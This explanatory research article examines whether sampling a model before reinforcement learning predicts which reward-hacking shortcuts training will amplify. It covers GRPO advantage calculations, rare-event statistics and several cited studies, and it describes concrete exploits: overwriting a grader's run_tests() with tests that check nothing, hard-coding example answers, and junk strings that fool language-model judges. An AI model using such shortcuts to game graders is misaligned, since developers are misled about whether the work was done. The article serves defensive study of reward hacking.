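# Screening a model for shortcut behaviours before reinforcement learning: does finding a shortcut predict that training will amplify it?

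## What does it mean for a model to support a shortcut before training?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or a second model grades them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other work that a machine can check. The check nearly always covers less than the whole task, so some answers pass even though the model has not done the work. Such an answer is a shortcut, and when a model learns to produce shortcuts during training, researchers call it reward hacking.

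Developers can sometimes find shortcuts before training by sampling the model and reading its outputs. A screen is a check of this kind. Its value depends on whether training will amplify a shortcut found in the samples, and whether training is safe when the samples contain none. The answers to both questions depend on what it means for a shortcut to be "in" the model already.

### A task with two ways to pass

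In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two small open models on 992 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. One puzzle is to find the largest number that can be made by joining the binary forms of three integers end to end; for 1, 2 and 3 the answer is 30. The prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution, `run_tests()`, but does not show its code. A model can solve the puzzle, or it can write its own `run_tests()` that checks nothing, which the environment will then run. Code that compiles gets half a point, and code that passes either the real tests or the model's own tests gets three more, so both approaches can receive the same total of 3.5 points.

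The policy is the model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The starting policy is the model as it is when reinforcement learning begins, whether or not it has already been fine-tuned. A rollout is one sampled response, and the reward is its score. The grader is whatever produces that score, which here is a set of tests but elsewhere can be a rule or a language model acting as judge.

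Deng and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses, or rollouts, for each prompt (16 in their default setting) and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. The difference, usually divided by the spread of rewards in the group, is the rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of rollouts that scored above the average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

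Suppose that fifteen of sixteen attempts at the binary puzzle compile but fail, earning 0.5 each, and one overwrites the tests and earns 3.5. The average is about 0.69, far below the overwriting attempt's reward, so training makes overwriting more likely. If ten of the others had solved the puzzle honestly, the average would be about 2.6 and the same shortcut would gain much less. If all sixteen earn the same reward, the comparison yields no signal. The calculation treats an honest 3.5 and a dishonest 3.5 the same way. Prime Intellect, in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), wrote that each rollout carries effectively one bit of information, which is whether it did better or worse than the group.

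### Why not just close the loophole?

In this example, rewarding only the hidden tests easily fixes the problem, but at production scale the fixes do not keep up. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged over 10% of them. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, and it excludes whatever the review missed. Anthropic acknowledged that some flawed environments slipped through and that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some correct flags. It later added that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

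Running the training to see whether it amplifies a shortcut takes a lot of time and compute. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of a training run on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. Even for a 4-billion-parameter model, Deng and colleagues estimate that one run takes about 49 hours on an A100, a data-centre processor, and they ran each of their eight test recipes ten times. Developers can also add a monitor to the reward during training, but Deng and colleagues warn that this can teach the model to disguise the shortcut instead of dropping it.

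Sampling a model before training takes far less compute than training it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured a starting policy on 4,000 responses, about 5% as many as one of their training runs generates. If those responses predict what training will do, screening would save a lot of compute.

### Three meanings of "support"

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) applied this concept to language models. They studied correct solutions, but their distinctions also apply to shortcuts.

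A language model picks each token with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and never returns exactly zero. Every finite string that the generation rules permit therefore has some positive probability, including the overwritten test, the honest solution and a page of random letters. In this sense, every starting policy supports every shortcut. However, some samplers, including the one Deng and colleagues used in training, discard the least likely tokens at each step, so some strings can't be generated until the policy shifts. This cut-off is a setting of the sampler, so adjusting it changes the support even if the model stays the same.

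Detectable support is a more useful notion. A shortcut has detectable support if it appears in the starting policy's samples at a stated sample size, prompt set and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how varied the samples are). If a shortcut occurs at rate *s*, then *n* independent samples contain at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. At a rate of one in a thousand, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% with a hundred samples, 63% with a thousand, and 98% with four thousand. The claim that a model does not use a shortcut is therefore incomplete without the number of samples.

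A shortcut meets the stricter condition of trainable support when reinforcement learning raises its frequency under a stated reward, recipe and training length. Wu and colleagues call a question accessible when the model's chance of a correct answer exceeds a chosen level. A similar level for shortcuts, above which training would amplify them, cannot depend on the policy alone. The grader also has to reward the shortcut, the reward has to exceed the group's average, and the run has to last long enough for the gains to accumulate.

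The experiments of Lyu and colleagues show how much detectable and trainable support can differ. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a language model as judge. Some judges mark junk as correct, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before any tampering, 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses fell into one of 14 families of such junk, so a sample of that size was enough to detect the shortcuts. But training used 256 rollouts per step, so even a judge that accepted every junk response would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 of them per step on average, or about one every 36 steps. Lyu and colleagues call this expected number of rewarded rollouts per step the exposure. It is the policy's rate of producing the shortcut (its propensity), times the judge's rate of accepting it, times the number of rollouts per step. Control runs, which started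 from the same model after a short round of fine-tuning on its own correct answers, showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

At that rate, a smaller screen of 4,000 samples would find no shortcuts in the same model about two times in three.

### Four possible outcomes

Crossing the result of the screen with the result of training gives four cases.

| | Training amplifies the shortcut | Training does not amplify it |
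|---|---|---|
| **Screen finds the shortcut** | Correct warning | False alarm (false positive) |
| **Screen finds nothing** | Miss (false negative) | Correct all-clear |

All four cases occur. A planted shortcut from Prime Intellect is an example of a correct warning. Its researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded particular words. "Copper" appeared in 0.31% of stories at the start and in half of them after 45 steps.

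False alarms can also involve common behaviour. On easy problems, which the starting policy already solved in most attempts, Lyu and colleagues found shortcuts that stayed flat throughout training despite exposures of up to 9.4 rewarded rollouts per step. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found that training can reduce a known shortcut. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a grader that accepted the right product and one designated wrong answer per problem. At the start, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the rewarded probability, averaged over problems. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5%. This is a toy setting, but it is small enough that the researchers could compute every probability exactly, so sampling error cannot explain the fall.

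Developers worry most about misses, where screening finds no shortcut but training produces one. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model's reward-hacking rate was 0.0% under every prompt prefix tested before reinforcement learning, and reached 49.8% afterwards under the prefix used in training. The printed 0.0% is compatible with any true rate below 0.05%. At that upper limit, a run with 256 rollouts per step would produce the shortcut about once every eight steps. The two rates alone do not show whether the sample was too small to detect the shortcut or training moved the policy to new behaviour.

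Lyu and colleagues trained an untampered policy against a judge that a policy had exploited in earlier research. Only 5 of 76,800 training rollouts contained a known shortcut, and none took hold. At that rate, a screen of 4,000 samples would usually have found no shortcuts, correctly predicting that none would take hold.

The closest large body of evidence on how often to expect each case concerns correct solutions rather than shortcuts. Wu and colleagues compared which questions a model could solve before and after training, allowing it thousands of attempts at most of them. One trained model solved 2,388 questions that its starting policy also solved and only 48 that the starting policy did not, and it failed 175 that the starting policy had solved. If shortcuts behaved the same way, a developer who sampled that heavily would rarely miss a shortcut that appeared after training. That is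 a big assumption, and few screens sample so much. The comparison also doesn't measure how much more often a model solves a question after training. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but the questions count as "preserved" because the starting policy could solve them given enough tries.

The split may be much more even for failures that the grader rewards. *CriticHack* (2026) concerns robot policies trained on rewards computed from camera images. In one set of 20 training runs, 11 amplified the error of handling the wrong object.

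The labels also depend on the length of the run. "Tuesday", the rarest word in the Prime Intellect experiment, went from 0.16% of stories to 47.7% in 100 steps. It was about 300 times as common as before, but it had not yet taken over under a rule that requires it to appear in half of all rollouts. In a short run, slow growth also looks the same as no growth. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, for example, Qwen models learned to exploit coding tasks very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

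### Whether, which, when and how far

A claim that a screen "predicts reward hacking" can mean four different things, and success at one does not carry over to the rest.

Whether a shortcut grows during training can depend on whether we measure its share of all answers or only of rewarded ones. Suppose 2% of starting answers take the shortcut, 18% are correct, and training eliminates everything the grader rejects. The shortcut's share of all answers rises from 2% to 10%, but its share of rewarded answers stays at 10%. Li and colleagues describe two camps, one holding that models inherit reward hacking from the starting policy and the other that training amplifies it. Part of that disagreement may come from using different measures. In Li and colleagues' experiment, when the grader accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, that answer's average share of rewarded answers went from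 12.8% to 16.0%, a change within the noise. But after training, nearly every answer earned reward and true accuracy was 84%, so about 16% of all answers took the shortcut, compared with roughly 3% planted in the starting model's training data. Trainable support concerns the shortcut's frequency among all rollouts, which grew severalfold.

When a grader has several flaws, knowing which shortcut will grow first lets a developer repair the most urgent flaw. A screen can predict this order correctly without predicting whether any of the shortcuts will grow. The first shortcut to grow also does not always end up as the dominant one. In three of four runs where Lyu and colleagues had planted two shortcuts in the starting policy, the second began to grow rapidly 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300.

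A shortcut's onset is the first training step at which it passes a stated frequency. Lyu and colleagues looked for a rise of at least five percentage points, sustained over two consecutive evaluations, whereas Deng and colleagues waited until half of all rollouts were hacks. Deng and colleagues also counted sabotaged tests attached to working code as hacks, so their count includes some attempts that gained nothing. If a run never reached the halfway mark, they used its final step as the onset. This keeps every run in the data, but it records those runs as late onsets, so an accurate onset figure can hide the fact that the shortcut never became that common.

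How far a shortcut spreads is the hardest thing to judge from a single run. Li and colleagues trained ten copies with the shared wrong answer, differing only in their random seed, and the final share of rewarded answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56%. The average final share was above the starting share, but the median was below it.

A forecast can also be right about which shortcut training will exploit first but less accurate about when. In six runs with two planted shortcuts each, Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted which one training would exploit first. Exploitation took off early in all six runs, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, though still within the range they had recorded beforehand.

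## How is support measured, and what does finding none establish?

Each of these predictions starts from an estimate, based on a finite sample, of how often the starting policy takes the shortcut. A few hundred responses are enough to measure a shortcut that appears in one response out of twenty, but one that appears once in ten thousand is much harder to measure. A training run that draws tens of thousands of responses can therefore produce behaviour that a smaller screen missed.

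### How many samples are enough?

If a shortcut appears at rate *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance reaches 95% when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* for small *p*, a screen needs roughly 3/*p* samples. For a 95% chance of finding a shortcut, it needs about 3,000 samples if the rate is one in a thousand, and about 300,000 if the rate is one in a hundred thousand.

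The same reasoning in reverse limits how high a rate a screen could have missed. If *n* samples produce no hits, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A shortcut with no hits in Lyu and colleagues' 4,000-sample screen could still have a rate of up to 0.075%. At that rate, it would appear about 58 times in one of their runs of 76,800 rollouts, or about once every five steps.

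| Samples with no hits | 95% upper limit on the rate | Occurrences this allows in 76,800 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,304 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 230 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 58 |
| 76,800 | 0.0039% | 3 |
| 230,400 | 0.0013% | 1 |

To bring the expected number of occurrences below one, the screen has to generate more than three times as many responses as the training run, whatever the run's length. An expected count of one still leaves a 63% chance that the shortcut appears at least once. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 4.5 million samples. These figures assume that the shortcut's rate stays where it started, but training is meant to change the policy's behaviour.

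The true rate may be far below the upper limit, and a few dozen occurrences may be too few to matter. Lyu and colleagues calculated that a shortcut with no hits in 4,000 samples would earn at most 0.19 rewards per step, even from a judge that always accepted it. That is a tenth of the lowest exposure at which any shortcut took off in their main runs. In their set-up, finding no hits was therefore good evidence that a shortcut would not take off, although it could not show that the shortcut would never appear.

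### Intervals and smoothing for rare rates

The Wald interval, the standard textbook interval for a proportion, extends 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*) to either side of the observed rate *p̂*, where *n* is the number of samples. With no hits, the observed rate and the margin are both zero, so the interval excludes every rate above zero. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) calculates how often the interval contains the true rate. With 600 samples, a nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of one in a thousand only 45% of the time, and a rate of one in ten thousand only 6% of the time. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate come from samples with no hits.

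The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using exact binomial probabilities. For one hit in 4,000 samples, it runs from about 0.0006% to 0.14%, so its ends differ by a factor of more than 200. For no hits, its upper end is 0.092%, a little above the rule of three, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side.

Precision depends more on the number of hits than on the number of samples. McGrath and Burke recommend a margin of error between a tenth and a half of the rate. By their figures, a margin of 40% of the rate takes about 24,000 samples when the rate is one in a thousand and 240,000 when it is one in ten thousand. Both samples would contain about 24 hits.

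Zero also causes problems in calculations that need a single number for each shortcut. A rate of zero makes exposure zero whatever the judge accepts, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Lyu and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a hit and half a miss to the data, so that *k* hits in *n* samples become (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). No hits in 4,000 samples then gives 0.0125%, a sixth of the upper limit. No hits in 100 samples gives 0.5%, forty times as much, even though the model may be the same. For an unseen shortcut, the smoothed rate depends only on the sample size, so it can't be used to compare two unseen shortcuts screened with different numbers of samples. Deng and colleagues instead replace zeros with a small positive value.

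### When a few prompts account for most of the risk

These formulas assume that every response is equally likely to show the shortcut. In practice the likelihood varies from prompt to prompt, and an average over all prompts can hide a few on which the shortcut is common.

Suppose there are 1,000 training prompts and the pooled rate is 0.1%. If every prompt has that rate, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing the shortcut. If ten prompts have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero, the pooled rate is the same, but a group drawn on one of those ten has an 81% chance of containing the shortcut. Those ten prompts would give training repeated chances to reward the shortcut.

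Finding no shortcuts is also weaker evidence when the shortcut is concentrated in a few prompts. If the 0.1% is spread evenly, 4,000 responses miss it less than 2% of the time. If the 4,000 are instead 40 responses on each of 100 random prompts, the screen includes none of the ten affected prompts about a third of the time. Lyu and colleagues took their 4,000 samples as 16 responses on each of 250 problems. If a shortcut always appeared on some problems and never on others, those samples would count as only 250 independent draws. The upper limit on the shortcut's rate would then be 1.2% instead of 0.075%, and a rate of 1.2% would produce about 920 occurrences in the run.

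Deng and colleagues sampled responses to every training prompt. For the task with overwritten tests, they drew 1,024 responses per prompt, about a million in total. If none of the responses to a given prompt shows the shortcut, the upper limit on the shortcut's rate for that prompt is still 0.29%.

Extrapolation is one alternative to sampling every prompt heavily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour. They converted each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the score of the riskiest query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to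 forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

The method is meant for deployment, where the model does not change. It uses ten data points, so its results are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the sample. It also needs a non-zero probability for every query. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues got this from the probabilities the model assigned to a specified output. That is difficult for a shortcut in code, because a model could write the same shortcut in thousands of ways.

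### Matching the training conditions

A rate measured on one set of prompts may not hold on another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how likely each of 12 models is to produce a rare failure in which a response consumes excessive resources. The estimates varied substantially with both the model and the distribution of prompts. A screen should therefore draw its prompts from the training set, in the same proportions.

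The screen should also keep the exact prompt format used in training, including any fixed text that training adds. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two models on tasks whose tests they could tamper with, ending each training prompt with a sentence promising that the test would pass perfectly. After training, both models exploited the loophole in nearly every attempt when the prompt included that sentence, and almost never when it didn't. The experiment compared prompts on trained models rather than starting policies, but each model's weights were identical in both conditions, so the difference came from the prompt.

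Temperature can matter as much. Lowering it makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely tokens rarer. Suppose a shortcut begins with a token that has a 1% probability at temperature 1, and a single alternative has the other 99%. At temperature 0.7, which Deng and colleagues used in training, the first token's probability falls to about 0.14%. Their sampler also applies a cut-off, keeping only the smallest set of tokens that together hold at least 95% of the probability. Here the alternative meets that threshold alone, so the sampler would never choose the shortcut's token. A screen at temperature 1 without the cut-off would therefore find a shortcut that training could not reach at first. If the screen used the cut-off, it could miss a shortcut that training would easily reach at temperature 1 with no cut-off, the settings Lyu and colleagues used.

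### What counts as a hit?

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing any conclusion. If a detector catches only half the cases of a shortcut, the upper limit after 4,000 clean samples doubles to 0.15%, or 115 occurrences in the run. If the shortcut isn't on the detector's list, the clean samples put no limit on how often it occurs. The detectors that Lyu and colleagues built for their 14 families of junk skip any response that contains a boxed answer or real mathematical work.

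Attempted, successful and rewarded shortcuts also need separate counts. In the task where a model can write its own tests, Deng and colleagues call those tests harmful if they pass a placeholder solution that just returns 0, reject the reference solution, or check less than the hidden tests do. Harmful tests can lead to three different results:

| What the model writes | Attempted shortcut | Successful shortcut | Reward |
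|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution that passes its own harmful tests | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Wrong solution that fails its own harmful tests | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Correct solution with harmful tests attached | Yes | Not needed | 3.5 |
| Correct solution without harmful tests | No | No | 3.5 |

Deng and colleagues count the first three rows as hacking. A failed attempt earns no more than any other program that compiles, so including it overstates how often training will reward the shortcut. Counting only successes understates it, because GRPO gives the whole response one score. When a correct solution comes with harmful tests, training reinforces both.

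Some rewarded failures are not the kind of shortcut developers worry about. In a second environment, Deng and colleagues showed the model a few example tests and rewarded any code that passed them. They counted a response as a hack only if it passed every example and none of the other tests, as happens when a model hard-codes the example answers. They put flawed but genuine algorithms that passed the examples, and so also earned full reward, in a separate category. These algorithms were relatively common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate during training. A single initial count of undeserved rewards would have consisted mostly of flawed algorithms, which mattered less.

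Keeping the policy's rate separate from the grader's acceptance rate also saves work, because a developer who changes the grader does not have to sample the policy again. When Lyu and colleagues added a newer judge, they reused the rates they had already measured.

### Estimating rates that are too low to sample

If direct sampling takes more responses than the training run, a developer needs a way to estimate very low rates from fewer responses. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried importance sampling, which draws responses from a different distribution, the proposal, where the rare event is more common, and then corrects for the difference. Suppose the reasoning starts with certain words in one in a hundred responses from the proposal, but only one in a million from the model under study. Each sampled exploit that follows those words then counts as one ten-thousandth of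 an exploit in the estimate.

For a set of problems *T*, EleutherAI estimated the exploit rate as:

*p̂* = (1/|*T*|) Σₜ (1/*m*ₜ) Σᵢ *E*ₜ(*x*ᵢ) · *p*ₙ(*y*ᵢ | *t*) / *q*ₙ(*y*ᵢ | *t*)

Here *m*ₜ is the number of attempts on problem *t*, and *y*ᵢ is the first *n* words of the reasoning in attempt *i*. The model under study continues from *y*ᵢ to produce *x*ᵢ, and *E*ₜ is 1 if the result exploits the grader and 0 otherwise. The final fraction is the correction, the probability that the model would have written *y*ᵢ itself divided by the probability that the proposal would write it.

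The method needs openings that lead to exploits but that the model might plausibly write. To get them, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on programming questions paired with exploitative solutions, without any reasoning. It then let this copy, the donor, reason before answering. The donor still exploited the grader in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally showed that it meant to. EleutherAI expected this reasoning to stay close to the original model's style, because the fine-tuning had not trained it directly. EleutherAI used the first words of the donor's reasoning as the openings.

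EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, using about 1,200 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each problem had a grader with one known flaw, a secure grader for comparison, and a hint about the flaw in the prompt. For example, one grader skipped every test if the code contained a particular phrase, and another let the submission supply its own validator. EleutherAI fine-tuned the model on exploits of 14 types, kept 10 types for testing, and dropped two because their problems were poor. It saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and compared the estimates with the exploit rate in ordinary responses, using 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints.

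| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were roughly 100 to 100,000 times too low. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is imprecise because it rests on about two exploits in 10,000 attempts, but that can't explain a 100,000-fold gap. The estimates were also erratic, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose. The late estimates were too high, and some exceeded 100%, which is possible because each hit carries a weight that can be greater than one.

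For screening, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. If the policy at checkpoint 1 went into a run of 76,800 rollouts, the estimate would imply almost no chance of seeing an exploit, while the measured rate would imply about 22 exploits. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates and still works when an estimate is exactly zero.

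Four of the exploit types produced no hits in ordinary sampling until checkpoint 25. With 64 attempts at each of their 62 problems (3,968 in total), each early zero was compatible with a rate of up to about 0.076%. By checkpoint 228, the rate for these types was 44%, so finding no exploits in about 4,000 samples does not rule out a high rate after later training. Fine-tuning on exploits caused this rise, so it does not show how often reinforcement learning would do the same.

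### Exploits without any plan to exploit

The estimator is correct on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every opening the model might write, but an estimate from a finite sample can still be badly wrong. If the proposal rarely produces the openings that usually come before an exploit, most samples will not include them and the estimate will be too low. Occasionally a sample will include one with an enormous weight, and the estimate will be far too high.

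EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind ordinary exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 6, three of the four exploits had no such words. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had none, and by checkpoint 44 the share had fallen to 16.7% of 192. EleutherAI described the exploits as looking accidental at first and deliberate only later, because early in training the model mostly reasoned in an ordinary way and happened to write code that got past the flawed grader. The donor's openings steered the model towards deliberate exploits from the first few words, so the estimates missed the accidental route that was more common early on. A keyword search can overlook a plan described in other words, and four exploits are very few, but the trend across the three checkpoints is clear.

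This also affects screens that look for bad intentions in a model's reasoning. A grader rewards accidental exploits as much as deliberate ones, and a screen of the reasoning alone would have missed most of the early cases here.

Other methods avoid a separate proposal. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. It pauses generation at intervals and shifts the sampling budget towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal activations. On safety-related tasks, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling. It would probably help less with accidental exploits if the activations don't distinguish them until the model writes the code.

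### Can the trend predict which exploits emerge?

The estimates were far too low, but their growth over the first few checkpoints could still be informative. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates for each exploit type and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. The rate passed 10% in 6 of the 16 cases.

It scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Openings from the donor gave an AUC of 0.90 at the earliest cut-off and 1.00 one checkpoint later. Openings from a donor in a different model family gave 0.63 and then 0.82. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 0.27 and then 0.52, no better than chance.

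EleutherAI also tried skipping the openings and tracking the probability that the model gave to example exploits, which scored 0.50 and then 0.45. A similar measure worked much better for Lyu and colleagues. When they replaced their sampled rates with the model's total log-likelihood for each junk string, the AUC for predicting which shortcuts training would amplify barely changed, from 0.974 to 0.976. The difference may be due to the type of shortcut. A single brace can be written only one way, so its probability covers most of the behaviour, whereas one example program is a tiny fraction of all the programs that exploit the same flaw.

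EleutherAI cautioned that its prediction task was too easy. All six positive cases came from the model it fine-tuned on exploits, and most of the negative cases came from control models fine-tuned on unrelated data. Any measure that could distinguish exploit training from other training would have scored well. Only 12 of the 60 pairs behind the AUC compare exploit types within the exploit-trained model, and those 12 involve just two negative cases. EleutherAI also gave conflicting accounts of whether the fine-tuning data included the exploit types it later tested. If it did, their emergence is even less surprising.

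The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples, because it was cheaper and its learning curve was more predictable. In reinforcement learning, the model has to come across an exploit by itself, and the same run might amplify some exploits and not others. A developer faces the harder task of predicting which ones it will amplify.

Measuring the trend also requires at least two checkpoints, so it can provide early warning during training but can't be used to screen a model before training. At the early checkpoints, the estimates for exploit types that emerged late were generally only slightly lower than the estimates for types that emerged early.

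## How does reinforcement learning amplify a sampled shortcut?

Predicting a shortcut's growth from its starting rate also requires knowing how training changes that rate. GRPO amplifies a rare shortcut only if the shortcut appears in a rollout, the grader accepts it, its reward exceeds its group's average, the update raises its probability, and the change carries over to other prompts.

### Sampling and acceptance

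Lyu and colleagues sampled 256 rollouts per step, 8 for each of 32 prompts. At that batch size, a shortcut with a starting rate of 0.1% occurs 0.26 times per step on average. The chance that it occurs at least once in a given step is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. In the other 77% of steps, the update can change the shortcut's probability only as a side effect of changing the probabilities of other responses. If the rate stayed the same, about 8% of runs would go the first ten steps without the shortcut occurring.

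Reinforcement learning does not directly reinforce a shortcut that the policy never samples. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as a competition between types of response, and in its equations a type that starts at zero probability stays there. But in real networks, training on one response can also raise the probability of others that have not yet appeared.

The grader then has to accept the shortcut. If it accepts 60% of occurrences, the run rewards the shortcut about once every six or seven steps. The other 40% can make the shortcut rarer, because a rejected shortcut scores below average in a group where another response earned a reward. Lyu and colleagues saw this in their own runs, where the strings they had planted became rarer unless the judge accepted them.

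### How much is one reward worth?

Suppose that a share *q* of a group of 8 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average reward is *q*, so each rewarded rollout lies 1 − *q* above it. The squared distances from the average add up to 8*q*(1 − *q*). Dividing that sum by 7, as the usual formula for a sample does, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation. The advantage of a rewarded rollout is therefore:

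(1 − *q*) / √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7) = √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*))

At *q* = 0.2 this is about 1.9, and at *q* = 0.64 it is about 0.7. These values of *q* are close to the shares of responses that Lyu and colleagues' vulnerable judges accepted early in training, 19% to 23% on hard prompts and 61% to 67% on easy ones. The same accepted shortcut therefore pushed the policy more than two and a half times as strongly on a hard prompt as on an easy one.

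These two values are calculated as if every group had the average share of rewards. A real group of 8 rollouts has a whole number of rewards, and at least one if it contains an accepted shortcut. Averaging over the possible results for the other seven rollouts, assuming they are independent, lowers the advantages to about 1.6 and 0.64 but hardly changes the ratio between them.

| Rewarded rollouts in a group of 8 | Advantage of each rewarded rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout |
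|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The groups in the first and last rows give no signal because every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, notes that such groups are common even when the grader makes no mistakes, and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out.

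A shortcut is reinforced most strongly when no other rollout in its group earns a reward. If the policy earns a reward on 20% of attempts, all eight rollouts in a group fail about 17% of the time, and the prompt provides no training signal. If one rollout in such a group is instead an accepted shortcut, it receives the largest possible advantage, 2.47.

Some versions of the formula divide by 8 instead of 7 when computing the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 2.0 and 0.75 instead of 1.9 and 0.7. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the standard deviation, which gives 0.8 and 0.36. In all of these versions, a rewarded response gets a larger advantage on a hard prompt than on an easy one.

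### When does a shortcut gain on average?

Since accepted occurrences push a shortcut up and rejected ones push it down, its direction over many steps depends on the average. Let *a* be the shortcut's acceptance rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If the group's average stays close to *q*, the shortcut's expected advantage is:

[*a*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *a*)*q*] / σ = (*a* − *q*) / σ

This is positive only if *a* is greater than *q*. The average *q* includes the shortcut's own rewards, but they don't change the condition. If the shortcut makes up a share *p* of rollouts and the grader accepts everything else at rate *b*, then *q* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and *a* − *q* = (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*). A shortcut therefore gains on average only if the grader accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other outputs.

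In one run, Lyu and colleagues' judge accepted a fake system message on 30% of problems, compared with 26% of the starting policy's outputs overall. This shortcut had an expected advantage of only about 0.09, and it stayed flat. A shortcut accepted 61% of the time would have had an expected advantage of about 0.8 in the same run.

The pass rate that a shortcut must beat also changes during training. A shortcut that the grader accepts 60% of the time becomes more common while the policy's other outputs pass 20% of the time, but less common once honest learning has raised their pass rate to 70%. If the grader always accepts a shortcut, the other outputs can match its pass rate but never exceed it.

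Rad and colleagues apply the same comparison to all wrong answers at once. They define *J* as the share of correct answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In their model, wrong answers disappear if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. Grader errors slow learning but don't change the outcome unless they push *J* below zero. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with randomly corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when *J* was above roughly zero and fell when it was below.

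Naturally occurring grader errors can follow the same pattern. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with test suites that accepted some incorrect code but still favoured correct code on average. The share of accepted wrong answers fell slightly in one set of runs and stayed flat in the others.

This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but a shortcut may be very different from the average wrong answer. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so that *J* is 0.85. If all the accepted wrong answers come from one trick that always works, that trick is accepted more often than correct answers, and its expected advantage is positive despite the high *J*. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a similar problem with averages, finding that nearly half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs, which were concentrated on tasks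 that a static check could predict. A screen therefore needs a separate acceptance rate for each shortcut.

### From one update to other prompts

The update multiplies each rollout's advantage by the direction that makes the rollout more likely. Clipping is the standard way to limit this update, and it works by capping the gain from changing a rollout's probability. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping has little effect on the direction of training when steps are small.

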